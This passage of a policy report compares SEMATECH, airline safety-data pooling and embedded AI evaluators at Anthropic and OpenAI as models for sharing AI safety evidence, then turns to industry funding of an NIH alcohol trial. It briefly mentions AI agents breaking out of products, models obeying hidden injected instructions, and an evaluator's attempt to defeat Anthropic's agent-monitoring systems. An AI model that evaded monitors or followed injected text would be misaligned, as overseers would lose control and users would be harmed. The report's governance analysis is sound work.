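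The members had signed an agreement with rules on proprietary information, but the kind of work they did together probably protected their secrets at least as well. Suppose engineers from Intel and Motorola are testing a stepper, a machine that projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer. They use the same test pattern and record how accurately the machine aligns it, how many wafers it processes per hour and how often it breaks down. They agree on what is wrong and ask the supplier to fix it. Each engineer later helps fit the improved stepper into their own company's production line without needing to know the other company's settings.

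SEMATECH also found it could test machines one at a time, using computer models to simulate the rest of the production line. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that this method was as accurate as running a full line and 25% faster. The method also reduced the need for a member's complete recipe.

The separation was not complete. Making it complete would have defeated the purpose, since the engineers brought good practices from their companies and SEMATECH adopted many of them. They also brought pet projects that had little to do with SEMATECH's strategy, so it set up an investment council to stop managers from competing for contracts. An AI institute that borrows engineers would need a similar check, particularly if a few large companies supply most of the engineers.

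### Comparing numbers without names

SEMATECH also collected about 50 performance figures from its members and circulated them without names. A company could recognise its own figures and see how it ranked, but could not tell whose the others were. One member found that it paid more for electricity than anyone else and used the data to negotiate a lower price.

According to GAO, SEMATECH members who discussed their manufacturing problems often found that they had been guarding similar trade secrets. AI companies might find the same of some of their safety methods. But anonymous reporting protects companies less well in a small group. If only five developers report how often their models obey hidden instructions, and one is known to have far more users than the rest, the others may be able to identify its figures.

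The members could also discuss the industry's future needs without revealing their plans in detail. A technology roadmap sets out what an industry will need and by when, such as machines that can print circuit lines 0.35 microns wide by 1993, but each company decides how to use them. SEMATECH grew partly out of roadmap workshops and encouraged the industry to continue them. A speaker at a National Academies symposium credited the consortium with promoting industry-wide roadmaps and tests without weakening competition among its members.

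Roadmaps can also cause a whole industry to make the same mistake. In the mid-1990s, SEMATECH's international offshoot and Selete pressed suppliers to build machines for larger wafers. Demand then slumped, and Ham and colleagues found that the suppliers that had kept to the timetable, spending $25 million or more on each machine, were worse off than those that had ignored it. A roadmap for AI safety could likewise lead everyone to rely on one monitoring method, so funding a few alternatives would be wise.

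### What the 1984 antitrust law protects

American antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. A company that wins a private antitrust case can normally collect three times its losses, so the risk of a lawsuit might deter rivals from doing even harmless research together. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced that risk but did not remove it.

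Under the Act, a court cannot treat a joint research venture as automatically illegal and must weigh its effects on competition, including any benefits. If the venture has registered, a private plaintiff who wins a suit over conduct covered by the registration can recover only actual losses, plus interest and legal costs. A supplier that proved $10 million in losses would therefore get about $10 million instead of $30 million.

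To register, a member of the venture writes to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing the agreement, naming the parties and describing the venture's nature and objectives. The government then publishes a general description in the Federal Register, its official journal. The venture must report later changes in membership to keep its protection. Registration does not mean that either agency has approved the venture, and both can still sue it.

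The Act does not protect companies that use a research venture to fix prices, divide up customers, or exchange information about costs, sales or prices that the research does not reasonably require. This limit matters for exchanges like SEMATECH's comparison of electricity bills, because cost data can help a company cut waste but can also help rivals coordinate prices. A joint project by AI companies to develop a safety test would fit the Act much better than an agreement on when to release models.

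Congress extended the protection to joint production in 1993, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Collaborative R&D*. More than 575 research consortia had registered by the end of 1995, but some would surely have formed anyway. Webre noted that companies had been announcing almost one joint production venture a week even before the law covered them, and thought America's adversarial business culture was a bigger obstacle than antitrust law.

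### Did members spend less on research?

Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations of what SEMATECH did for its members. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, companies used it to pay for research they would otherwise have neglected because competitors would also benefit, so their total research spending should have risen. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, they used it to avoid duplicating each other's work, so spending should have fallen. If 14 companies each spend $1 million testing the same machine, one shared test could give them the same knowledge and save $13 million in total.

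The study used financial data on 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993 to compare research spending as a share of sales at members and non-members. It allowed for each company's age, its usual level of spending and changes that affected the whole industry in a given year. Membership appeared to reduce the share by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. Irwin and Klenow applied a typical figure of 1.4 points to the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion, which gave a reduction of about $300 million a year. They concluded that the evidence favoured sharing, and argued that companies should not need a subsidy to do something that saves them money.

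That figure is much less certain than it looks. The data included only six of the 14 members, and companies had chosen whether to join. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, found that the published results had swapped the columns for research as a share of sales and as a share of assets. One reported reduction of about 1 percentage point should have been about 0.01. Twelve of the 71 companies did not make or design semiconductors. Flamm and Wang removed unsuitable companies, added others and extended the data to 1998. Their results suggested that members' research spending had fallen somewhat, but the estimates were imprecise and changed with the method and the choice of companies.

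They also disputed the conclusion about subsidies. Companies may do too little research even when nobody copies them, because an invention can be worth more to the public than its inventor can charge for it. Sharing the early steps of a project can also make the later steps affordable, so cooperation could increase research spending.

Companies' safety budgets would therefore be a poor measure of an AI institute's success. A company might spend less because a shared test had replaced five private ones, or because it was using the institute as an excuse to shrink its safety team. An evaluator would have to look at what work was still being done.

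It is even harder to establish whether SEMATECH revived the American industry. Irwin and Klenow point out that the dollar fell at about the same time, a trade agreement limited Japanese competition, and demand shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors. They found no clear effect on members' investment or productivity. SEMATECH also had expensive failures, including a $75 million investment in GCA, an American maker of steppers that later closed.

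The best evidence that SEMATECH was useful is that companies kept paying for it. Its budget averaged about $160 million in 1997 and 1998, with no federal money, compared with about $200 million when the government paid half. Some of the later money came from foreign companies, which SEMATECH had begun to admit to certain projects, but Flamm and Wang report that private contributions were higher than before the subsidy ended. This shows that members thought the work was worth the price, but not that they would have built the consortium without public help in 1987, when nobody knew whether rivals could work together.

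### Complaints from small firms and former members

The minimum payment of $1 million kept many small companies out. Executives at Cypress Semiconductor and other small firms said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more. GAO interviewed executives at ten chipmakers that had not joined, and most said the main reason was a lack of resources. These companies had generally received little or no benefit from SEMATECH, but five of the executives thought it was doing at least a moderate amount to help the industry's competitive position.

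Members also got earlier access to the results. At first, a supplier that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Small firms' taxes therefore helped fund equipment that their larger competitors could buy first. SEMATECH relaxed the rule in 1991, partly because suppliers needed more customers, but members kept the right to order and receive new machines first.

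The president of VLSI Research, a firm that monitored the industry, defended special benefits for members by arguing that nobody would pay dues if outsiders got the same advantages free. This argument supports giving members early access to equipment, but it does not justify charging small companies a higher share of their sales. GAO suggested an associate membership with access to part of the programme. Four of the executives it interviewed said that information, workshops or technical papers would help them most, and SEMATECH could have provided these at little cost.

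LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had shifted from developing advanced manufacturing processes to funding equipment companies. They were right about the change, but the original programme had depended on knowledge that members would not share. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, also found that SEMATECH's first aims were hard to achieve.

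The change gave suppliers with SEMATECH contracts an advantage over those without. Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992) said that SEMATECH's record should be "a warning rather than a blueprint" for government support of supposedly precompetitive technology. Research can be precompetitive for the companies that commission it and still affect competition among the companies that carry it out. If large AI developers ran an institute that hired testing firms, their choices could decide which of those firms survived.

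### The AI equivalents of machines and recipes

AI developers could share some safety work as readily as chipmakers shared equipment tests, but other safety work is closer to the manufacturing recipes that AT&T and its competitors kept to themselves.

| AI safety work | Nearest equivalent at SEMATECH | Prospects for sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods and scoring rules | Common methods for evaluating machines | Good, since a company can use them without revealing its model |
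| A standard format for incident reports | Agreed definitions of performance figures | Good for the blank form, harder for completed reports |
| A secure testing facility | The shared clean room | Good if each company's model stays separate |
| Failure rates | Anonymous performance figures | Fair, if enough companies take part |
| Model weights, training data and training methods | Members' manufacturing recipes | Poor, since companies compete on them |

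Some safety research falls between these categories. Work on human feedback, for example, also improves the product, so a developer could treat it as a commercial secret. An institute could still ask companies to describe the problem and a way to measure progress, and leave each company to develop its own solution. If a safety method mattered enough to share in full, researchers could use public money to develop a version that no company owned.

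AI developers also have a different interest in test results than SEMATECH's members did. Those members were chipmakers testing machines they intended to buy, so they wanted to hear about every fault. An AI developer that joins a testing consortium is usually submitting a product it wants to sell, and it could lose customers over a bad result. The banks, hospitals and public agencies that buy AI systems are more like the chipmakers. If they paid for shared tests of their suppliers' products, they would have good reason to make the tests demanding.

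## Aviation safety data and embedded AI assessors: disclosure to a trusted third party

American airlines share more sensitive information than SEMATECH's chipmakers did. They give records of their own near misses and mistakes to a trusted third party, an organisation that receives confidential data from rivals and releases only what the agreed rules allow. These rules prevent outsiders from learning which airline made which mistake.

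In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each tried letting outside assessors work inside the company, see evidence that the public cannot, and publish findings that name the company. Neither company can stop a report about itself, but each has the right to redact confidential passages before publication.

### How airlines pool their mistakes

The airlines' system is called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started it with the industry in 2007. According to NBAA, the trade association for business aviation, the FAA pays for the system and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, handles the data. Flight Safety Foundation noted in 2015 that joining costs an operator very little.

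For example, suppose pilots approaching an airport among hills sometimes get an automatic warning that the ground is too close. Each airline already collects data from its flight recorders and written safety reports from its crews. One airline finds two such warnings in a year, blames the pilots and retrains them.

The airline also sends its records to ASIAS, which removes identifying details. ASIAS then combines the written reports with flight-recorder and radar data to reconstruct what happened on each flight. Analysts search the pooled records using machine learning and tips from people in the industry. In this case they find 40 warnings from 14 airlines, nearly all at one low-altitude turn that air traffic controllers ask pilots to make. The route is at fault, which no airline could have worked out from two warnings.

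A working group of participants looks at the problem first, then passes it to a joint government and industry team, which can ask for a fuller study. Any remedy is voluntary. In this case, controllers might agree to make the turn at a higher altitude, and ASIAS would keep counting warnings to see whether the change worked.

Each airline can also log in to a private portal and compare itself with the rest. It might learn that it has 9 warnings per 10,000 landings, against a norm of 5, but it can't see any other airline's figure. ASIAS shares less with outsiders. For example, it has given safety groups in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region its definitions and some pooled results that don't identify any airline.

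The ASIAS website describes this process but gives no example of a real hazard that was fixed as a result. Growing participation is some evidence that operators find ASIAS useful. In August 2015 it had 45 airlines and 15 business operators. By April 2019 it had 47 airlines and 88 business operators, along with 12 universities, five manufacturers and two maintenance companies, according to NBAA (2019).

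Small operators have the most to gain, because many do not fly enough to measure their own risks. If a certain kind of near miss happens once in 10,000 flights, an operator with 3,000 flights a year will see none in about three out of four years. A pool of 47 such operators would see about 14 a year.

### Never for punishment

ASIAS rules allow participants to use the information only to find, monitor and reduce safety problems that affect the whole system, not to punish an airline or use a rival's record to win customers. Airlines submit data voluntarily and still own it, and no other participant can see it directly. MITRE must have no commercial interest in the data, but it has worked with the FAA for decades, so it is more clearly independent of the airlines than of their regulator.

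These promises limit who can use the data. *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (Guzzetti, 2013), an audit for the US transport department, found that the FAA's own safety inspectors still had limited access to the system. Inspectors with full access might spot a dangerous airline sooner, but airlines would then have a good reason to report less. Passengers also can't use the data to choose a safer airline.

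Aviation can keep pooled safety data out of enforcement because the FAA can investigate an airline in other ways and punish it on other evidence. American AI developers have no equivalent regulator. If they pooled incident reports on the same terms, the pool might become the main source of evidence about those incidents, and nobody could use it to hold a developer responsible.

### What AI developers tell one another

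The nearest equivalent in AI is a voluntary information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum announced the agreement on 28 March 2025 and called it the first of its kind. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how the sharing works, so outsiders can't judge whether it resembles ASIAS or consists only of occasional emails. Even publishing a yearly count of the warnings exchanged would help, and it wouldn't reveal any confidential information.

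Antitrust law makes developers cautious. Felstead lists four kinds of agreement that could cause legal trouble: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and exchanging competitively sensitive information. One developer could safely warn another about a new form of prompt injection. But if the developer added that the fix would delay a launch by six weeks and raise the cost of each query, the rivals would have exchanged information they could use to coordinate. A joint promise to pause development when models become too dangerous is riskier still, because it restricts output directly.

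The 1984 law that protected SEMATECH reduces these risks for registered research ventures but does not remove them. Until 2024, companies could also consult joint guidelines in which the two federal antitrust agencies accepted that collaboration between competitors can benefit consumers. That year, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety cooperation the law permits. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies from cooperating, even if their fears are unfounded.

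The law is not an absolute barrier, since OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint pilot evaluation in 2025, and a company that would prefer to say nothing can use it as a convenient excuse. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), commercial rivalry and social awkwardness also matter. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Cotra writes that private sharing of safety evidence between AI companies has "been tried and it's very difficult in practice", and that researchers mostly learn about rivals' safety work from published documents.

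A trusted third party could remove some of the legal difficulty by receiving the whole warning, deleting the launch date and the cost, and passing on the descriptions of the attack and the fix.

### Forty-seven airlines and five developers

Removing names hides an airline's identity because many other airlines could have sent the same report. There are only a handful of AI developers, so it hides them much less well, even if a neutral body publishes only averages.

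Rounding averages does almost nothing to hide one company's incident rate in a small pool. Suppose five developers report how often their AI agents cause serious incidents, and the average is 6.0 per million sessions. One developer leaves, and the average for the other four is 4.0. If those four developers' rates have not changed, anyone can calculate the rate of the one that left as 5 × 6.0 minus 4 × 4.0, or 14. Rounding the averages to one decimal place makes that answer uncertain by less than half an incident. Rounding gives real protection in a large pool. If a company with the same rate left a pool of 47, and the other 46 averaged 4.0, the same subtraction would give anything from about 9 to 18.

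Written reports are even harder to anonymize, because each developer has its own products, tools and release dates, and competitors follow them closely. A report that an agent broke out of a coding product in the week of a launch would effectively identify the developer.

The comparison with airlines is also slightly inexact, because airlines operate aircraft that other companies build. Their closer equivalents in AI are the banks, hospitals and software firms that use models. There are thousands of them, and an institute could pool their incident reports much as ASIAS does. Developers are more like aircraft manufacturers, only five of which took part in ASIAS in 2019.

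For developers, an institute would do better to share hazards without the statistics. If hidden text in a calendar invitation can hijack an assistant, other developers need to know the text and the fix, but they hardly need to know whose assistant failed first. The institute could also wait to describe the flaw until several companies had fixed it. Developers that can't count on anonymity would still want a firm rule, probably in law, against punishing them based on their reports, since an institute cannot guarantee what a regulator or court will do.

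### Six assessors with company laptops

Pooled anonymous data is little help in judging whether a particular company is behaving safely. Outsiders used to rely largely on testing models shortly before release to judge this. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is too late and too narrow. A misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before its release. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, cites a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose early in development, so a test of the finished model could not have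 caught it. Apollo Research wants "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with the same access as employees.

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun to embed METR employees in the company. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to examine this material and report their conclusions.

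In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares these arrangements with a third, under which the consulting firm Accenture evaluates Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk teams | Less than METR has | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
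| Payment | None, apart from free use of AI models | Anthropic pays | METR takes no money from AI companies |
| Publication | No company veto | More limited rights than METR has | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's control | Can remove material in predefined categories | Can limit what Accenture publishes | Can remove confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic made a real concession by giving up a veto, which would have let it suppress an unwelcome report. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), a report for French readers, makes this concession its main point. But Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories it may remove. An assessor who thinks the company is applying a category too broadly can complain publicly, as long as the complaint doesn't reveal the passage.

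OpenAI's right to request a delay matters because a model may be out of date within months. An eight-week delay protects users if the company needs the time to fix a security flaw, but if it wants to launch a product first, customers will get the warning after they have bought it. A neutral body could require a stated reason for each delay and set a maximum.

### Who pays the resident examiner?

Accenture's finances are very different from METR's. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is at least $200 million a year from each, or two and a half times the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Its staff are supposed to attack Anthropic's new models, check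 their alignment and test their safeguards, while Accenture depends on Anthropic for income and software.

Anthropic acknowledged the problem when it announced the deal. It said the money should come from a pooled fund or government, but that neither source existed yet. It has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

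METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It does not accept money from AI companies, or donations made by or at the direction of employees of the leading ones. It can refuse this money because other donors are currently generous. METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR does use large amounts of free computing on the companies' models, which it discloses. A company could withdraw both the computing and METR's access to internal evidence, but losing the access would harm METR far more.

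Independence depends on more than money, though. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts people from AI companies. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from judging Anthropic. He also argues that METR is too small and notes that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

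The last objection seems the most serious. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiner. The social ties should be handled like those of the Alignment Project's advisers, with clear rules on who must stay out of which review. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose conflicts it can't remove.

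METR's record offers some evidence against Gyges. In March 2026 it published an account of one employee's three-week attempt to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The employee found several new vulnerabilities. In October it published a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which someone from METR and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found new weaknesses. But both companies could fix these flaws and take credit for inviting the testers, so neither case shows what happens when a finding seriously harms the company.

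### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A harder test of the redaction right came in November, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. That speedup bears on how soon AI systems might improve themselves faster than people can supervise them.

METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

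The main published measurement uses an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

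According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic allowed METR to share its highest-level conclusions but "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

This is a respectable reason. A list of the methods that had sped up Anthropic's research would be valuable to every competitor, and anyone who worries about the pace of AI should not want competitors to have it. But the same cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, so nobody outside can separate the two motives.

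Heavy redaction was almost unavoidable because the assessment looked at what makes research faster, and the best evidence on that is also the most useful to competitors. In a study of whether a model obeys hidden instructions, the company can remove a few technical details and still leave in the failure rate. The right to redact also covered any non-public information in the assessment. That sounds broader than the predefined categories Anthropic described in October, perhaps because the work had started in August under earlier terms.

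### What readers can still conclude

Readers can be fairly confident that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks has sped up, because every analysis METR reported gave a figure above 1. The size of the speedup is much less certain. The benchmark results alone could reasonably support any estimate from 1.4 to 1.9 times.

Accepting the figure of about two requires some trust in METR. The figure is close to the published benchmark estimate, so the hidden evidence evidently did not move METR's estimate far from it. But METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the conclusion to most, but not all, of the METR staff involved. Outsiders can't tell whether they would have agreed with the majority. The estimate that AI caused 80% of the speed-up is the hardest to check, and METR called it substantially uncertain.

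People often accept an assessment's conclusions without seeing the evidence. Four days after the assessment was published, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it had led many people to expect self-improving AI sooner. They may be right, but they changed their minds largely on the word of a few people who saw documents that nobody else can read.

Cotra had warned against this in a September essay, arguing that good investigators publish enough evidence for other scientists to reach their own view. This also lets the public tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra wrote of METR's earlier report on the Hugging Face incident that, for a careful reader, "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". Six weeks later, readers of METR's Anthropic assessment could not interpret its findings as well as METR could.

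The access still revealed something that outsiders could not have found. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

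The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement and the private wording behind it, which is good evidence that the company was not using redaction simply to remove criticism.

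### Vouching for evidence that stays hidden

METR negotiated a protection that any institute should copy. It may always disclose that a company has used its right to redact, and whether a finding depends heavily on what the company removed. In the November assessment, METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, though some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

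Such statements also let readers compare reports. In February and March 2026, METR studied the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote each company a private report, a little like an airline's private benchmark, and published a joint one. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore give that report more weight than the November one without seeing what is missing from either.

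A neutral body could go further by appointing a second reader who had not worked on the assessment. This person would read the full version under the same confidentiality rules and publish answers to a few set questions: whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion, whether any of it counts against it, and whether a competent person reading only the public version would be misled. Daniel Krewski's team did something similar, on a larger scale, for the Six Cities study.

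A second reading need not take much work. METR spent about 27 person-weeks at Anthropic, and at the Health Effects Institute's ratio of review costs to research costs, a second reading would take a little over two person-weeks. The company would have to show its confidential material to one more outsider. It might reasonably insist on approving the security arrangements, but it should not choose the reader.

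The neutral body could also settle disputes over what to remove. Suppose an assessor writes that a new method cut the computing needed for a training run by 31%, and the company wants to delete the sentence. An arbitrator might rule that the method is secret but that the public can know the saving was "between a quarter and a half". A range often gives readers most of what they need, but a company that decides for itself what to remove has little reason to offer one.

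Finally, secrets become less sensitive over time, so the institute could keep the full report private at first and publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anybody changed a word. After two years, say, the company would have to release the text unless the arbitrator agreed that it was still dangerous. Anyone could then check that the text matched the fingerprint and judge whether the assessors had been right. The release would come too late to influence decisions about the models in question, but expecting it would give the assessors a reason to be careful and the company a reason not to redact too much.

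### The third party as a target

An organization that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents that it considered near misses. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had mistakenly left exposed. They failed, and METR believes that no sensitive information got out in either case. It has since increased its spending on security.

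METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename, as METR (2026) explained in February. This secrecy also protects companies from each other, since METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. A researcher who has seen how one company trains its models will still know it when working at the other, so an institute should probably keep separate teams and impose a waiting period before anyone moves between them.

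When assessors work on a company's own premises and computers, there are fewer copies of its data for a thief to steal, but the company might be able to see which files they open and guess what they will write. ASIAS offers a partial alternative. According to the article *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)*, its founding idea was to query data on the airlines' own servers and combine the results. An AI institute could count incidents across companies this way without holding the raw logs, although it would still need people on site to check that the logs were complete.

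An institute that wanted both an incident pool and embedded assessors would have to keep them separate. Airlines report their mistakes to ASIAS because nobody will use the reports against them, whereas an embedded assessor's job is to publish judgements about a named company. If the same staff did both, any confidential incident report could end up in the next public assessment, so developers would write their reports more guardedly.

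## The NIH alcohol trial and Meta's election study: sponsor influence in two partnerships

A company that cannot cut anything from a finished report can still shape the research behind it by helping to choose the question or by controlling the data. Formal rules barred companies from interfering with the findings of a US government trial of moderate drinking and a university study of Facebook and Instagram. The rules failed in the drinking trial, whose design favoured the drinks companies that were paying for most of it. They worked fairly well in the social media study, but the researchers depended on Meta, which owns both platforms, for their data and knowledge of how its systems worked.

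### What sponsorship does to medical results

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research, combined 75 papers. Each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

| Outcome | How often it occurred in industry-sponsored studies, relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
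|---|---|---|---|
| Results favoured the product's effectiveness | 1.27 times | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 times | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 times | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 times | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 of every 100 independently sponsored studies favoured a product, about 76 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The interval for harms is so wide that almost nothing can be concluded from it.

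The industry studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks, such as assigning patients to treatments at random and following them up, and better on blinding (hiding who received which treatment). The reviewers concluded that industry sponsorship introduces a bias that these checks miss. The University of Sydney (2017), where one of the reviewers worked, listed the ways a sponsor can influence a study, starting with the framing of the question and the design. For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak competitor in an otherwise faultless trial.

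Bias may not explain the whole difference, because companies have good reason to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. Also, the review covers companies testing their own products, so its figures don't apply directly to an AI institute with several funders.

Mixed funding may slightly reduce sponsor influence. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that, among 409 highly cited trials with industry sponsors, the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those that also had other funders. But 80% is still high, and the gap may exist only because companies choose to be the sole funders of the trials they most expect to succeed.

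### Who paid for the drinking trial

Since the 1970s many studies have found that moderate drinkers have less heart disease than non-drinkers. Critics replied that some of the non-drinkers had given up alcohol because they were already ill. A randomised trial could avoid this problem, and the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism (NIAAA), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), backed one called the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial. It was to recruit 7,800 people aged 50 or over with a raised risk of heart disease. Half would have one drink a day and half would have none, for an average of six years.

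The NIAAA expected to provide $20 million over ten years, and private donors had promised $67.7 million, according to Healio's *NIH ends funding for study of moderate alcohol consumption, CV health* (2018). Private donors would therefore have provided 77% of the combined $87.7 million, although the press usually put the total cost at $100 million. The corporate donors were Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard. Williams reported in *Anheuser-Busch Won’t Fund Controversial NIH Alcohol Study* that Anheuser-Busch InBev withdrew a $15 million commitment in June 2018.

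The money took an ordinary route through the Foundation for the NIH, a non-governmental body that raises private funds for the agency's research. The foundation had received $1 billion from companies and other donors since 1996, according to *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?*, a history of the controversy.

Both sides wanted the government's name on the trial. Kenneth Warren, the NIAAA's acting director when the fundraising began, told the New York Times that a government trial would be more credible than one the drinks industry funded directly. The newspaper's investigation, which WRAL republished as *A Study Examines Alcohol’s Benefits. The Industry Is Funding It*, also quoted Lorraine Gunzerath, a retired NIAAA adviser. She said an institute for preventing alcoholism could never have spent so much of its own money on a possible benefit of alcohol. An NIAAA proposal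 from June 2013 suggested attributing the funding to NIH grants without naming the original donors.

The NIH as a whole could easily have afforded the trial. It was spending more than $30 billion a year on research, and the trial's $87.7 million, spread over ten years, was about 0.03% of that. The choice to rely on drinks companies therefore reflected the NIH's priorities more than a shortage of money.

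### The firewall came too late

George Koob, who became the NIAAA's director in January 2014, described the foundation as a "firewall" that kept donors out of the research. An agreement with the foundation barred the NIAAA from approaching donors to raise money or telling them who would get the grant. But by the time the NIAAA formally asked for outside funding, its staff and the eventual lead scientist had been talking to the companies for more than a year.

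| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2013 | NIAAA staff draft a business case for industry funding |
| Late 2013 to early 2014 | Scientists and officials present the trial to beer and spirits executives |
| December 2014 | The future lead scientist answers companies' questions in a conference call |
| Early 2015 | The NIAAA formally asks for outside funding through the foundation |
| Late 2015 | The NIH announces the grant |
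| 2016 | The NIH selects the lead scientist |
| February 2018 | Enrolment begins |
| May to June 2018 | The NIH suspends enrolment, then ends the trial |

The scientist was Kenneth Mukamal of Harvard Medical School. He and John Krystal of Yale spoke at a beer industry convention in Philadelphia, at the Distilled Spirits Council's headquarters in Washington, and to liquor executives at a luxury hotel in Palm Beach. One of their slides called the trial "a unique opportunity to show that moderate alcohol consumption is safe". After the talks, Gunzerath told the executives that their money would be welcome.

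Accounts differ on who first thought of approaching the industry. Gunzerath claimed credit for the idea, but *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge, 2020) found that the researchers had approached Diageo first. In both accounts, the idea did not come from the companies.

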